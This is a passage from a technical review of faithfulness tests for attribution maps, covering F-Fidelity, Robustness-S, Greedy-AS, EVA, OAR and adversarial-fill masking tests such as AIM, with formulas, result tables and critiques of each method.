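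More agreement doesn't necessarily mean more accurate scores, because a test that always favoured smooth maps would also be consistent. The mask shapes may also reveal the class, because Gomez and Mouchère based them on the network's own internal feature maps instead of drawing them at random. The network could then learn to use the shapes.

### Does the fine-tuned copy use the same features?

F-Fidelity scores the original classifier's maps on a fine-tuned copy. The digit with a label-revealing mark in its corner can therefore cause a problem here, as it does for ROAR. Suppose the mark is one pixel and the original network uses nothing else. Fine-tuning hides that pixel in up to a tenth of the images, which trains the copy to use the digit too, so a faithful map scores badly. This problem would be much less likely with a nine-pixel mark, because independent random masking at 10% would hide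 all nine pixels in only about one in a billion images.

Zheng and colleagues argue that light random masking smooths the classifier's response to small changes without altering its main behaviour. On unmasked CIFAR-100 images, the original ResNet scored 73.2% and the fine-tuned copy 73.1%, and their predictions mostly matched. A vision transformer's score fell more, from 50.3% to 46.9%. Masking more pixels during fine-tuning made the copies more robust but reduced their agreement with the original. On the few images compared, Grad-CAM maps from the original and the copy highlighted similar regions.

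None of this directly measures how much the networks' features differ. Two networks can make the same predictions for different reasons, and coarse Grad-CAM maps can look alike even when the networks rely on different details. The fine-tuning was also long, at 100 passes through the training images, as many as the ResNet's original training. With 10% of the pixels missing, the fine-tuned copy was right 73.0% of the time and the original 41.8%, so the two networks process masked images very differently, although they may still be similar on complete ones.

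The experiment by Jain and colleagues offers a better way to measure how much a fine-tuned copy differs from the original network. On the vision transformer, maps from a copy trained with another random seed did worse than the transformer's own, so even networks with the same design and training data can rely on partly different regions. A fine-tuned copy starts from the original's weights, so it should stay closer to the original than a copy trained with another seed. Researchers could check by scoring both networks' maps on each network. If each network's own maps do clearly better, the copy is a poor substitute.

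A mask-trained copy is sometimes unnecessary, so Zheng and colleagues recommend first measuring how much accuracy the original model loses under random masking. In some cases, their text classifiers lost little accuracy, and plain deletion ranked the noisy explanations almost as well as F-Fidelity did. Where the loss is large, counterfactual training avoids the mismatch by making the mask-trained model the one people use, but it can't be used to explain a classifier already in use.

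## Robustness-S: attacking only the features an explanation picks

Robustness-S, a test by Hsieh and colleagues, looks for the smallest change to a chosen set of pixels that makes the classifier switch to another class. Masking tests overwrite pixels completely, which causes side effects that then have to be dealt with. Robustness-S needs no fill value and no new network.

### Two assumptions, two scores

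The test assumes that even a small change to only the important features can alter the prediction, and that changes to only the other features affect it weakly. These assumptions correspond to necessity and sufficiency, respectively.

For a classifier $f$, an image $x$ with prediction $y$, and a set of pixels $S$, Robustness-S is

$$\epsilon^*_{S} = \min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq y,\ \ \delta_{\overline{S}} = 0.$$

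Here $\delta$ is the change to the image, $\overline{S}$ is every pixel outside $S$, and the last condition keeps those pixels unchanged. Hsieh and colleagues set $p = 2$, so the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Changing one value by 0.5 and changing 25 values by 0.1 each both have size 0.5.

A map that marks a relevant set $S_r$ gets two scores. Robustness-$S_r$ is the size of the smallest successful attack on the marked pixels, and lower is better. Robustness-$\overline{S_r}$ is the same measure for all the other pixels, with the marked ones held fixed, and higher is better. In an invented example, one map marks a dog's head and another marks the grass. Flipping the prediction takes a change of size 2 within the head, or 6 if the head is held fixed. It takes a change of size 8 within the grass, or 1.9 if the grass is held fixed,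 so the head is the better explanation on both scores.

Blank areas can also score well. If a 7 is drawn in white on black, adding a stroke in the right place turns it into a 9, so the black pixels there help to make it a 7. Deletion with a black fill can't measure their importance because they are already black.

### Running the attack

Hsieh and colleagues search for the minimum change with PGD restricted to the chosen set, running each attack for 100 steps. They adjust the size limit by binary search. If an attack succeeds within a limit of 4, the next might use a limit of 2, and if that fails, a limit of 3. The smallest successful change is an upper bound on the true minimum.

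They repeat this with the top 5%, 10%, 15% and so on up to 45% of the features, average the results over 100 random examples, and report the area under the curve.

A targeted version accepts only a switch to a chosen class $t$:

$$\epsilon^*_{S,t} = \min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) = t,\ \ \delta_{\overline{S}} = 0.$$

This addresses why the network chose $y$ and not $t$. For one handwritten 7, the explanation against 9 marked the blank area at the upper left, where extra strokes would make the digit look like a 9. The explanation against 2 marked the lower right, where a horizontal stroke would produce a 2.

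### Greedy-AS

Hsieh and colleagues also designed an attribution method that optimises these scores directly. The obvious approach, a greedy search that repeatedly adds whichever feature most improves the score, can miss features that look irrelevant separately but matter together.

Greedy-AS (the letters stand for "aggregation score") therefore tests features in groups. At each step it draws 5,000 random subsets of the features it hasn't yet chosen, adds each subset to the current set $S_r$, and measures the size $v$ of the smallest attack it can find. It then fits a linear regression,

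$$\min_{w,c} \sum_{S} \big(w^{\top} b(S) + c - v(S_r \cup S)\big)^2,$$

where $b(S)$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which features are in $S$. Each coefficient in $w$ estimates how much one feature changes the attack size on average, whatever other features are present. Game theorists call this a Banzhaf value. Greedy-AS adds the best 5% of features and starts again.

The regression accounts for most of the improvement. On ImageNet, plain greedy selection had a Robustness-$S_r$ of 58.45, slightly worse than the 56.11 for a random ranking. A single regression lowered the score to 47.07, and the full method reached 43.97. Explanations took 136 seconds per image, compared with 0.024 seconds for a plain gradient.

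### SHAP's reversal on ImageNet

Hsieh and colleagues compared Greedy-AS with earlier methods on a small network for MNIST (handwritten digits), a ResNet for ImageNet, and a classifier that sorts Yahoo! Answers text into ten topics. For text, the attack changes the vectors that represent the top five keywords, so the altered input may not correspond to any real words.

They also ran deletion and insertion, filling masked features with random values. The table gives some of the ImageNet results. "Leave-one-out" masks one feature at a time and records how far the class score falls. The attack scores and the masking scores have different units, so only the order within a column is meaningful.

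| Map | Robustness-$S_r$ (lower is better) | Robustness-$\overline{S_r}$ (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 43.97 | 31.62 | 219.52 | 183.66 |
| Gradient | 45.53 | 27.13 | 276.78 | 86.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 46.28 | 26.01 | 256.51 | 109.94 |
| Leave-one-out | 58.46 | 22.29 | 290.10 | 63.90 |
| SHAP | 60.02 | 18.25 | 143.27 | 28.06 |
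| Random | 56.11 | 17.98 | 314.82 | 31.73 |

SHAP has by far the best deletion score, yet attacking its top-ranked pixels is harder than attacking random ones. That gap is small, and the significance tests compare only Greedy-AS with the other methods, so SHAP may be about level with random here. On MNIST, it clearly beat random (101.49 against 193.75). The gap between SHAP and the plain gradient is harder to dismiss. SHAP scores much better than the gradient on deletion but clearly worse on the attack.

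The fill value doesn't explain the disagreement between deletion and the attack. Hsieh and colleagues repeated deletion on ImageNet with five constant fills between 0 and 1, and SHAP beat the gradient with every one. The fill did matter on MNIST, where SHAP, which used a baseline of 0, had the best deletion score with a fill of 0 but did worse than random with a fill of 1. Insertion agrees with the attack, since SHAP scored below random with five of the six ImageNet fills. Deletion is therefore the only one of the four scores that disagrees with the others.

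Hsieh and colleagues suspect that SHAP owes its deletion score to adversarial artefacts, which are pixels that are easy to disturb but mean nothing to a person. SHAP's maps looked noisy, and earlier researchers had found that selecting such pixels improves the deletion score. But the attack results fit this explanation poorly. If small changes to SHAP's pixels could easily upset the network, Robustness-$S_r$ should be low, but it is the highest in the table. The network seems to be sensitive to having these pixels overwritten with random colours, but not to small, carefully chosen changes to them. This is roughly what one would expect from a method that measures the effect of replacing features, so the deletion score may be deserved.

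### An advantage for gradients

The plain gradient, which researchers usually treat as a weak baseline, did surprisingly well. Greedy-AS took more than 5,000 times as long, and its lead over the gradient in Robustness-$S_r$ on ImageNet wasn't statistically significant. Hsieh and colleagues guess that the gradient benefits from not assuming a reference value. But Integrated Gradients, which does assume one, scored almost as well.

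A simpler explanation is that the test itself suits gradients. Over small distances, a network is roughly linear. Let $m$ be the predicted class's lead over its closest rival, and let $g$ be the gradient of that lead. The smallest change within $S$ that closes the gap then has size

$$\frac{m}{\lVert g_S \rVert_2}.$$

Suppose the lead is 1 and the gradients at three pixels are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1. Attacking the first two pixels takes a change of size 1, while attacking only the third takes a change of size 10. The best set of $K$ pixels is the $K$ with the largest gradients, so a gradient map comes close to optimising Robustness-$S_r$, at least while the attacks stay small. This advantage follows from the definition of the score, so a better search than PGD would not remove it.

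The results fit this account. The three gradient methods tested were the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, and Expected Gradients, which averages over many baselines. All three beat SHAP and leave-one-out on both attack scores and all three datasets. This is good evidence that gradients identify the pixels where a small change can flip the prediction, but weak evidence that gradient maps are faithful in any broader sense.

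Greedy-AS has an even more direct advantage because it optimises Robustness-$S_r$ itself. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking Robustness* that using this score to compare attribution methods therefore introduces bias. Hsieh and colleagues anticipated this objection, so they also reported deletion and insertion results. They argue that the tests are connected because an adversarial perturbation is the worst case of any perturbation, so if attacking the unmarked pixels doesn't change the prediction, masking them shouldn't either. This holds only if masking changes the image no more than the attack did, and masking half a photograph usually changes it far more.

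Later masking results were less favourable to Greedy-AS. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, tested it on VGG-16, another ImageNet network, where it had the lowest insertion score of 11 methods. They used fewer random subsets and larger steps than its inventors had, which may have lowered its score. Still, its strong insertion result on ResNet doesn't carry over to every network and setting.

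### Weak spots and normal evidence

A pixel can be easy to attack even if it wasn't part of the reason for the original prediction. For example, an attack can change the prediction from "dog" to "cat" by adding evidence for "cat" to a patch of background that the network would otherwise have ignored, without removing the evidence for "dog".

The BlockMNIST experiment by Shah and colleagues suggests how this could happen. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted a meaningless block that the networks hardly used. An attack confined to that block might still succeed by faintly drawing part of another digit, and a map that marked the block would then score well on Robustness-$S_r$.

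Hsieh and colleagues reply that the regions most susceptible to attack can still be meaningful. On one photograph of a Maltese dog, Greedy-AS concentrated on the face, while other methods gave noisier maps. They also asked 30 people with a computer science background to pick keywords in 30 texts. Greedy-AS matched the most popular choices most closely, with a mean average precision of 0.76, compared with 0.73 for Expected Gradients and 0.71 for the plain gradient. These results show that the explanations are plausible to people, but a network can rely on words or pixels that no person would choose.

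In another check, replacing the network's last-layer weights with random ones produced Greedy-AS maps with a rank correlation of only 0.18 with the originals, compared with 0.30 for gradient maps. So the maps do depend on what the network has learned. But a map of weak spots would too, so this check can't establish whether Greedy-AS maps show weak spots or normal evidence.

The perturbed images may also be unlike anything the network was trained on, even though they look normal to a person. The attack avoids the visible holes that masking leaves, but an optimiser chooses its changes because the network handles them badly. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) objects that Robustness-S and similar tests do not guarantee that a perturbed sample stays within the model's distribution. It proposes "trend tests", which evolve the model or the data instead of perturbing the test image.

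Kiourti and colleagues similarly object that the results of measures built on adversarial attacks depend on how robust the network is. This matters less when comparing maps on the same network, because every map is tested against the same weaknesses.

### What if PGD misses a smaller attack?

PGD gives only an upper bound on the smallest successful change, so the test can rank two maps in the wrong order. Suppose PGD finds a change of size 3 within one map's pixels and a change of size 4 within another's, while the true minima are 2.9 and 2. The test ranks the first map higher, although the second has the smaller true minimum and should rank higher. Fel and colleagues stress that a failed attack doesn't prove that no attack exists. They add that the PGD search favours Greedy-AS, which also uses PGD to choose its pixels and so tends to choose ones where PGD succeeds.

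An easy but partial check on the search is to compare Robustness-$S_r$ for an image as the marked set grows. Adding pixels to the set can never raise the true minimum, because every change that was possible before is still possible. If the measured value rises, the search must have missed a smaller change.

Verification methods give a lower bound on the smallest change that alters the prediction, by proving that no smaller change can. If the PGD result for one map is below the proven lower bound for another, the order of the two maps is certain. Hsieh and colleagues considered verification but found it too slow and its bounds often too loose.

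Fel and colleagues used verification to build an attribution method, EVA (Explaining using Verified perturbation Analysis). Verification passes ranges of values through the network instead of single numbers. If a unit computes $2a - b$, with $a$ between 0 and 1 and $b$ between 0.2 and 0.4, its output must lie between −0.4 and 1.8. Repeating this for every layer gives a range for each class score that includes every score the allowed changes can produce, though it is often wider than necessary.

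Let $\mathcal{B}$ be the set of all changes up to a given size, and let $\underline{f}$ and $\overline{f}$ be the lower and upper ends of the ranges. EVA computes a bound on what Fel and colleagues call the adversarial overlap, the most by which any rival class could overtake the predicted class $c$:

$$\overline{AO}(x, \mathcal{B}) = \max_{c' \neq c}\ \overline{f}_{c'}(x, \mathcal{B}) - \underline{f}_{c}(x, \mathcal{B}).$$

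If this is zero or negative, no allowed change can make a rival overtake $c$. The importance of a region $u$ is how far the bound falls when $u$ must stay fixed:

$$\mathrm{EVA}(x, u, \mathcal{B}) = \overline{AO}(x, \mathcal{B}) - \overline{AO}(x, \mathcal{B}_u).$$

For example, suppose the "dog" score could range from 2 to 5 and the "cat" score from 1 to 3. The bound is 3 − 2 = 1, so an attack may be possible. With the dog's head fixed, the ranges narrow to 4 to 5 and 1 to 2. The bound is now 2 − 4 = −2, which rules out an attack, and the head gets an importance of 3.

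Fel and colleagues divided each image into a 12 × 12 grid and scored the cells. The table gives their Robustness-$S_r$ results and insertion scores for ImageNet.

| Map | MNIST (lower is better) | CIFAR-10 (lower is better) | ImageNet (lower is better) | ImageNet insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.769 | 0.126 |
| RISE | 0.093 | 0.385 | 0.818 | 0.276 |
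| Greedy-AS | 0.061 | 0.013 | 0.612 | 0.047 |
| EVA | 0.069 | 0.025 | 0.758 | 0.289 |

EVA came second to Greedy-AS on all three datasets, barely ahead of the plain gradient. It did much better on masking tests, with the best insertion score on ImageNet and the best deletion score on MNIST (0.089, compared with 0.185 for second-place SmoothGrad). It was also fast on small networks, explaining 500 MNIST digits in 1.29 seconds, compared with 335 seconds for Greedy-AS.

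The contribution of verification is less clear. On MNIST, the tightest bounds gave better results than the loosest on every test. But when Fel and colleagues replaced verification with random sampling of the allowed changes, Robustness-$S_r$ improved slightly, from 0.069 to 0.067 on MNIST and from 0.025 to 0.022 on CIFAR-10. Sampling did worse on deletion and insertion and took more than ten times as long. Full verification was impractical for ImageNet, so Fel and colleagues estimated the ranges at the network's second-to-last layer by sampling and verified only what came after it, which means the guarantee no longer holds.

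They also prove that EVA's ranking gives the lowest possible Robustness-$S_r$ once the marked set is large enough to contain the smallest adversarial perturbation. The proof assumes that only one such perturbation exists, and it uses exact overlaps where the real method uses bounds. A verified EVA score can still misjudge a region's importance, because the score is the difference between two upper bounds, which isn't itself a bound. The smallest perturbation may also change nearly every pixel, and then the guarantee applies only once almost the whole image is marked.

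The Robustness-$S_r$ values in the table still come from PGD, so EVA does not fix the test itself. Showing which of two maps ranks higher would require verifying their scores, and the bounds are probably still too loose to do that for large networks.

### OAR: discounting unnatural graphs

Unnatural inputs are a more serious concern for graphs than for photographs. A graph neural network takes in nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A pixel can change by a tiny amount, but a bond is either present or absent, and deleting one can make the molecule chemically invalid.

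*Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how simple removal can fail. A network correctly labels a molecule as mutagenic (able to damage DNA) because it contains an amino group. A bad explanation marks a harmless carbon–chlorine fragment instead. When the test feeds the network only that fragment, the network still predicts "mutagenic" because it was never trained on such an incomplete molecule, so the bad explanation passes. Filling in the rest of the molecule with a generative model doesn't help, because molecules with chlorine in this dataset always have an amino group too, and the generator is likely to put one back.

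Their test, OAR (OOD-resistant Adversarial Robustness, where OOD means "out of distribution"), starts from a graph version of Robustness-$\overline{S_r}$, which holds the explanation fixed and measures the smallest number of edges outside it that an attacker must add or delete to change the prediction. They don't compute this directly because no successful attack may exist if the explanation is good, and an imperfect search for one that does exist could bias the comparison.

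OAR deletes a random share of the edges outside the explanation, repeats this many times, and averages the network's probability for the original class. A good explanation should keep this average close to the original probability. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024) points out that this relaxed version uses random perturbations and is no longer an adversarial attack. In this respect, OAR is closer to F-Fidelity than to Robustness-S.

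To discount unnatural graphs, Fang and colleagues train an autoencoder, a network that compresses graphs from the dataset and then reconstructs them. It reconstructs unusual graphs badly. If $L_i$ is the reconstruction error for perturbed graph $G'_i$, the score is

$$s = \sum_i w_i\, f(G'_i)_c, \qquad w_i = \frac{1/L_i}{\sum_j 1/L_j}.$$

Suppose three perturbed molecules get probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, with errors of 1, 1 and 8. The plain average is 0.60. The weighted average is about 0.81, because the third molecule looks so unnatural that it gets little weight.

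Fang and colleagues used each test to rank six explanation methods on four collections of graphs. They compared these rankings with a ranking by recall, which is the share of edges in the presumed correct explanation that a method finds. The table gives the share of the 15 pairs of methods that a test put in the same order as recall did, so a random ranking would average 0.5. SimOAR is a simpler version of OAR that drops the autoencoder and deletes only a small share of the edges.

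| Test | BA3 | TR3 | Digits as graphs | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Generative filling | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| SimOAR | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| OAR | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

OAR nearly reproduces the recall ranking on every dataset, while the two older tests do worse than chance on the digits. SimOAR achieves most of this improvement without the autoencoder, so the improvement seems to come from making light, random deletions around a fixed explanation. The autoencoder adds a smaller gain but brings a second opaque model into the test, which is one reason Fang and colleagues recommend SimOAR for most uses. SimOAR took 0.65 to 1.03 milliseconds per graph, still several times longer than simple removal.

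Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the recall comparison is imperfect, because the "correct" explanations come from how the data was made or from human knowledge, and a network may reach its answer in another way. With only six methods, one pair swapping places also changes the agreement by 0.07. When they scored individual explanations for networks that classify single nodes, agreement with recall was weaker, at 0.44 to 0.56 for OAR and 0.30 to 0.41 for removal.

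## Filling the mask with adversarial pixel values

Masking changes a few pixels drastically, while Robustness-S makes small changes but needs a separate attack for every set of pixels. A hybrid task fills the mask with values from an adversarial version of the same image. The researcher attacks the whole image once, then swaps original and attacked pixel values in the order given by the map. Each pixel changes only a little, so no grey patches appear, and the same attack can be used to compare any number of maps.

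### Undoing a one-step attack

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper proposed a version of this task in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024). They argue that a network may misclassify a blacked-out area as another object, so its class probability jumps up and down as pixels are removed. In their experiments, deletion gave a random ranking a slightly better (lower) average score than Grad-CAM, 0.302 compared with 0.310.

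Their replacement uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step relative of PGD:

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\right), \qquad \epsilon = \frac{1}{255}.$$

Here $L$ is the network's loss. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this attack moves every value by 1, the smallest possible change. The test starts from the attacked image and restores the original pixels, highest-ranked first. If the attack lowered the probability of "dog" from 0.9 to 0.2, restoring pixels in the order given by a good map should recover most of the lost probability within a few steps. The score is the area under the probability curve, and higher is better. The test can skip images where the attack fails to change the network's prediction.

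Nieradzik and colleagues compared 14 attribution methods and two controls, a random ranking and an edge detector. They used five convolutional networks and three datasets (ImageNet, pet photographs and chest X-rays), which gave 15 combinations. The table shows some of the average scores.

| Map | Undoing the attack (higher is better) | Insertion from blur (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
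|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.562 | 0.707 | 0.295 |
| Gradient | 0.544 | 0.638 | 0.293 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.496 | 0.772 | 0.321 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.488 | 0.712 | 0.295 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.477 | 0.786 | 0.310 |
| SmoothGrad-CAM++ | 0.441 | 0.708 | 0.427 |
| Edge detector | 0.315 | 0.564 | 0.332 |
| Random | 0.281 | 0.528 | 0.302 |

The plain gradient ranked second among the 14 methods on the new task and last on insertion from blur. Nieradzik and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad is the best method currently available. Nieradzik (2025) repeats this conclusion in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks for Microscopic Wood Identification*, a doctoral thesis that applies attribution maps to a network that identifies wood species.

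They had no ground truth to check the task against, so they judged it by how its results behaved. On this task, the random ranking came last and the edge detector second to last in all 15 combinations, as expected. Each control took its expected place in 12 combinations with insertion from blur, and in only two or three with deletion. The ranking of methods was also slightly more similar across combinations, with an average rank correlation of 0.466, compared with 0.432 for insertion from blur and 0.236 for deletion. The probability rose or stayed level at 96.7% of steps, while the curves for the older tests moved in the expected direction at only about 65%.

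### What a change of one colour level measures

These results are less impressive once one works out what such a small attack does. Over a change of 1/255 a network is close to linear, so the attack raises the loss by about $\epsilon\sum_i |\partial L/\partial x_i|$, and restoring pixel $i$ lowers it again by

$$\epsilon\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

Suppose the gradients at three pixels are 8, −4 and 1, and $\epsilon$ is 0.01. The attack adds 0.13 to the loss. Restoring the first pixel removes 0.08 of this, the second 0.04 and the third 0.01, so the best order is from largest to smallest absolute gradient. With the usual loss, $L = -\log p$, the gradients of the loss and of the class probability $p$ give the same ranking by absolute value. A plain gradient map therefore gives close to the best possible order, much as it did for Robustness-S.

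The same calculation explains the smooth curves. Restoring any pixel lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged, so the curve should rise steadily even for a useless map. A steady curve is good evidence that the image hasn't confused the network, but not that the map ranks the pixels correctly. When Nieradzik and colleagues used larger values of $\epsilon$, the curves became less steady, as one would expect if the network stopped behaving linearly.

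The controls are a better check, since a test that can't separate random maps from real ones is useless. But all 14 real maps are computed from the network, most from its gradients, so they could easily beat an edge detector on a test of agreement with the gradient. Consistency has the same weakness, because a test that favoured gradients everywhere would also rank methods consistently. The lead over insertion from blur was also small relative to the standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.31.

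Nieradzik and colleagues also used the test to choose how much noise SmoothGrad should add. Of four settings, the smallest scored best on the test and produced the map that looked best to them, while the largest scored best on deletion. Their preference for that map is partly a judgement of plausibility. The test result also follows from the linear argument, because SmoothGrad with very little noise is almost the plain gradient.

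A stronger attack, PGD with the same limit of 1/255, raised the success rate on chest X-rays from 95.8% to 100% and left the ranking of methods unchanged. This rules out failed attacks as the explanation for the ranking, but the test could still favor gradient-based methods, because PGD also follows gradients.

### Adversarial Information Masking

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, put adversarial values into the standard MoRF and LeRF procedure. Their test, Adversarial Information Masking, first runs ten steps of PGD on the whole image to get an attacked copy $x^{\mathrm{adv}}$. It then mixes the two images:

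$$x' = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot x^{\mathrm{adv}}.$$

The mask $M$ is 1 at the pixels to be replaced and 0 elsewhere.

Hsieh, Fang and Wei increase the size of the attack, beyond one colour level if needed, until replacing every pixel brings accuracy down to about chance. The size of the changes therefore depends on the network.

They replace up to half of the image and measure accuracy at each level. If $A_0$ is the accuracy on clean images, $A_{\text{all}}$ the accuracy with everything replaced, and $A^M_k$ and $A^L_k$ the accuracies at level $k$ in the two orders, the main score is the area between the curves,

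$$\mathrm{ABC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{A^L_k - A^M_k}{A_0 - A_{\text{all}}}.$$

Two other scores use one curve each. The area over the MoRF curve (AOC) averages $(A_0 - A^M_k)/(A_0 - A_{\text{all}})$, and the area under the LeRF curve (AUC) averages $(A^L_k - A_{\text{all}})/(A_0 - A_{\text{all}})$. For example, if accuracy is 90% on clean images and 10% after full replacement, a level with 30% accuracy in MoRF order and 80% in LeRF order contributes 0.75 to AOC, 0.875 to AUC and 0.625 to ABC.

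Hsieh, Fang and Wei see it as a strength of AIM that the three scores tend to agree on the best method. But ABC always equals AOC + AUC − 1, so any two of the scores determine the third, and some of this agreement follows from the formula.

The experiments compared the adversarial fill with zeros and with a neighbour-based fill adapted from ROAD, on images, audio and EEG (electrical recordings of brain activity). The image tests used three convolutional networks on ImageNet, pet photographs and brain MRI scans. SmoothGrad-CAM++ computes Grad-CAM++ on noisy copies of the image and averages the results.

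| Map | ABC, adversarial fill | ABC, neighbour fill | ABC, zero fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-CAM++ | 0.538 | 0.581 | 0.536 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.533 | 0.596 | 0.555 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.531 | 0.567 | 0.531 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.404 | 0.458 | 0.348 |
| Gradient | 0.362 | 0.426 | 0.314 |
| Random | 0.000 | 0.022 | −0.001 |

SmoothGrad-CAM++ ranks first with the adversarial fill, while Grad-CAM ranks first with the other two. Hsieh, Fang and Wei treat this as evidence that the choice of fill changes the conclusion. On images, however, SmoothGrad-CAM++ leads Grad-CAM by only 0.005, while the scores vary by about 0.1 across datasets and networks, and the two methods tie on AUC. The much larger gap between these coarse maps and the gradient maps appears with all three fills.

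The fill matters far more for audio spectrograms, which show how the frequencies in a sound change over time. The signed gradient scored 0.657 with the neighbour fill, the best of any method, but 0.003 with the adversarial fill, about the same as random. Taking the gradient's absolute value raised the adversarial score to 0.427. Hsieh, Fang and Wei suggest that the size of the gradient reflects the model's sensitivity better than its signed value does.

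The attack itself could produce this result. It pushes every input in whichever direction raises the loss, so inputs with large negative gradients raise it as much as those with large positive ones. A signed ranking puts these two groups at opposite ends, so the MoRF and LeRF curves fall together. This can't fully explain the result, because for EEG frequencies the signed gradient did better than its absolute value (0.258 against 0.145).

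### The random-ranking check

Hsieh, Fang and Wei propose that a random ranking should produce no gap between the MoRF and LeRF curves. If there is a gap, they suspect that the fill itself is causing it. The adversarial fill generally produced a gap closer to zero than the other two fills did.

Unfortunately, nearly any fill should pass this check. In a random ranking, the first $k$ pixels are a random set of $k$ pixels, and so are the last $k$. Whatever the fill does to one set, it does to the other on average, so

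$$\mathbb{E}\big[A^L_k - A^M_k\big] = 0$$

holds for adversarial values, zeros or bright green squares. Blücher and colleagues, who also score maps by the gap between the two curves, point out that it is "trivially" zero for a random explanation.

The image results confirm that the check can detect little. Zero fill passed it as well as the adversarial fill did, with a gap of −0.001. But with zero fill, masking random pixels lowered accuracy as much as masking the pixels Grad-CAM ranked highest (an AOC of 0.763 against 0.762), a distortion that a check on the fill should catch.

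Some other settings had larger gaps, such as 0.126 for zero fill on EEG time windows. These could come from using too few random rankings or reusing one random order for every recording. The check is useful for finding such problems.

The height of the random curve is more informative than the gap. Blücher and colleagues hide random regions and record how much of the original class probability remains. A high curve means the network still recognises what is left, so its outputs are more trustworthy. In their experiments, the fill affected this measure much more than the network or the region shape did. When the curve was very low, the random ranking beat established attribution methods in both orders.

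By this measure, zero fill is the outlier in the AIM results. Random replacement gave an AOC of 0.763 with zeros, 0.535 with the neighbour fill and 0.527 with adversarial values. Comparing the adversarial and neighbour fills isn't entirely fair to either, though, since a drop in accuracy under the adversarial fill may only mean that the attack is working.

### Thirty settings out of 48

Hsieh, Fang and Wei also checked whether MoRF and LeRF rank the attribution methods in the same order. The adversarial fill gave the highest rank correlation in 30 of 48 settings (their detailed audio results imply 31), compared with 10 for the neighbour fill and eight for zeros. Most of those settings were audio or EEG. On images, the adversarial fill gave the highest correlation in five of nine settings, and the neighbour fill did in the other four, including all three networks on ImageNet.

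The sizes of the correlations show much the same pattern, averaging 0.58 for the adversarial fill, 0.54 for the neighbour fill and −0.22 for zeros over the nine image settings. So there is good reason to prefer either of the first two fills to zeros on images, but hardly any to prefer one of them to the other.

Hsieh, Fang and Wei acknowledge that high consistency doesn't guarantee an unbiased fill. They give the example of a neighbour-based fill that ranks methods consistently but leaves readable information behind.

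A harder test would use images whose relevant pixels are known. Hsieh, Fang and Wei leave this to future work. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, built such a set to test other scores. They placed coloured circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books and took the backgrounds for every class from the same collection, so that only the shape reveals the class. The networks classified the images with about 99% accuracy. On this test, a good score is high for maps that match the shape and low for maps that don't.

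Domeniconi and colleagues found that average drop tracked the known answer worst and their own score tracked it best. Their score combines ROAD with rewards for compact maps and for maps that stay the same after masking. The shapes were often very small, which may favour a score that rewards compactness, and a network may need only one corner to recognise a triangle. Even so, we would learn more from running AIM and the task of Nieradzik and colleagues on these images than from another consistency check.

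### Can part of an attack stand for the whole?

The two adversarial tasks rank explanation methods very differently on images. In Nieradzik and colleagues' task, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient rank highest, and SmoothGrad-CAM++ is 11th of 14. In AIM, SmoothGrad-CAM++ ranks first and the gradient methods score far lower. The studies share three networks and two image collections, and the order of replacement doesn't explain the reversal either. Restoring the top-ranked pixels first is LeRF run backwards, and SmoothGrad-CAM++ still beats the gradient on AIM's LeRF score, 0.808 to 0.694.

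The strength of the attack might explain it. PGD computes the change to each pixel with all the other changes present. *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes two perturbed pixels that do nothing separately but together form part of a curve that fools the network. The effect disappears if only one of them is copied into the clean image.

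*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) gives a formula for the size of this effect. Under a simplifying assumption, the pairwise interactions in a perturbation $\delta$ add up to $\delta^{\top} H \delta$, where $H$ describes how the network's response to one pixel depends on another. Making an attack four times as large multiplies the separate effects of its pixels by four and their interactions by sixteen. The interactions hardly matter for a perturbation of one colour level, but they could matter a great deal in AIM, where the attack has to bring accuracy down to chance.

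Compact maps may have an advantage in this test. Grad-CAM and similar methods mark whole patches, so replacing the marked pixels copies neighbouring parts of the attack together. Replacing the isolated pixels marked by a speckled gradient map breaks up the attack's pattern. This would be another form of the bias toward smooth maps that affects ROAR and ROAD, and a random-rectangle control could test for it.

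There is also a more general problem. Let $\delta^*$ be the attack on the whole image and $S$ the marked pixels. Copying $\delta^*$ into $S$ is only one of the changes that an attacker restricted to $S$ could make, so

$$L(x + M\odot\delta^*) \;\le\; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon,\ \delta_{\overline{S}} = 0} L(x+\delta).$$

AIM measures the left side, using accuracy instead of the loss. The right side is the most damage that changes of the same size within $S$ could do. The difference between the two sides can vary by region. For example, an attack on a dog's head alone might change the prediction, while the head's portion of an attack that also relied on the background might have little effect.

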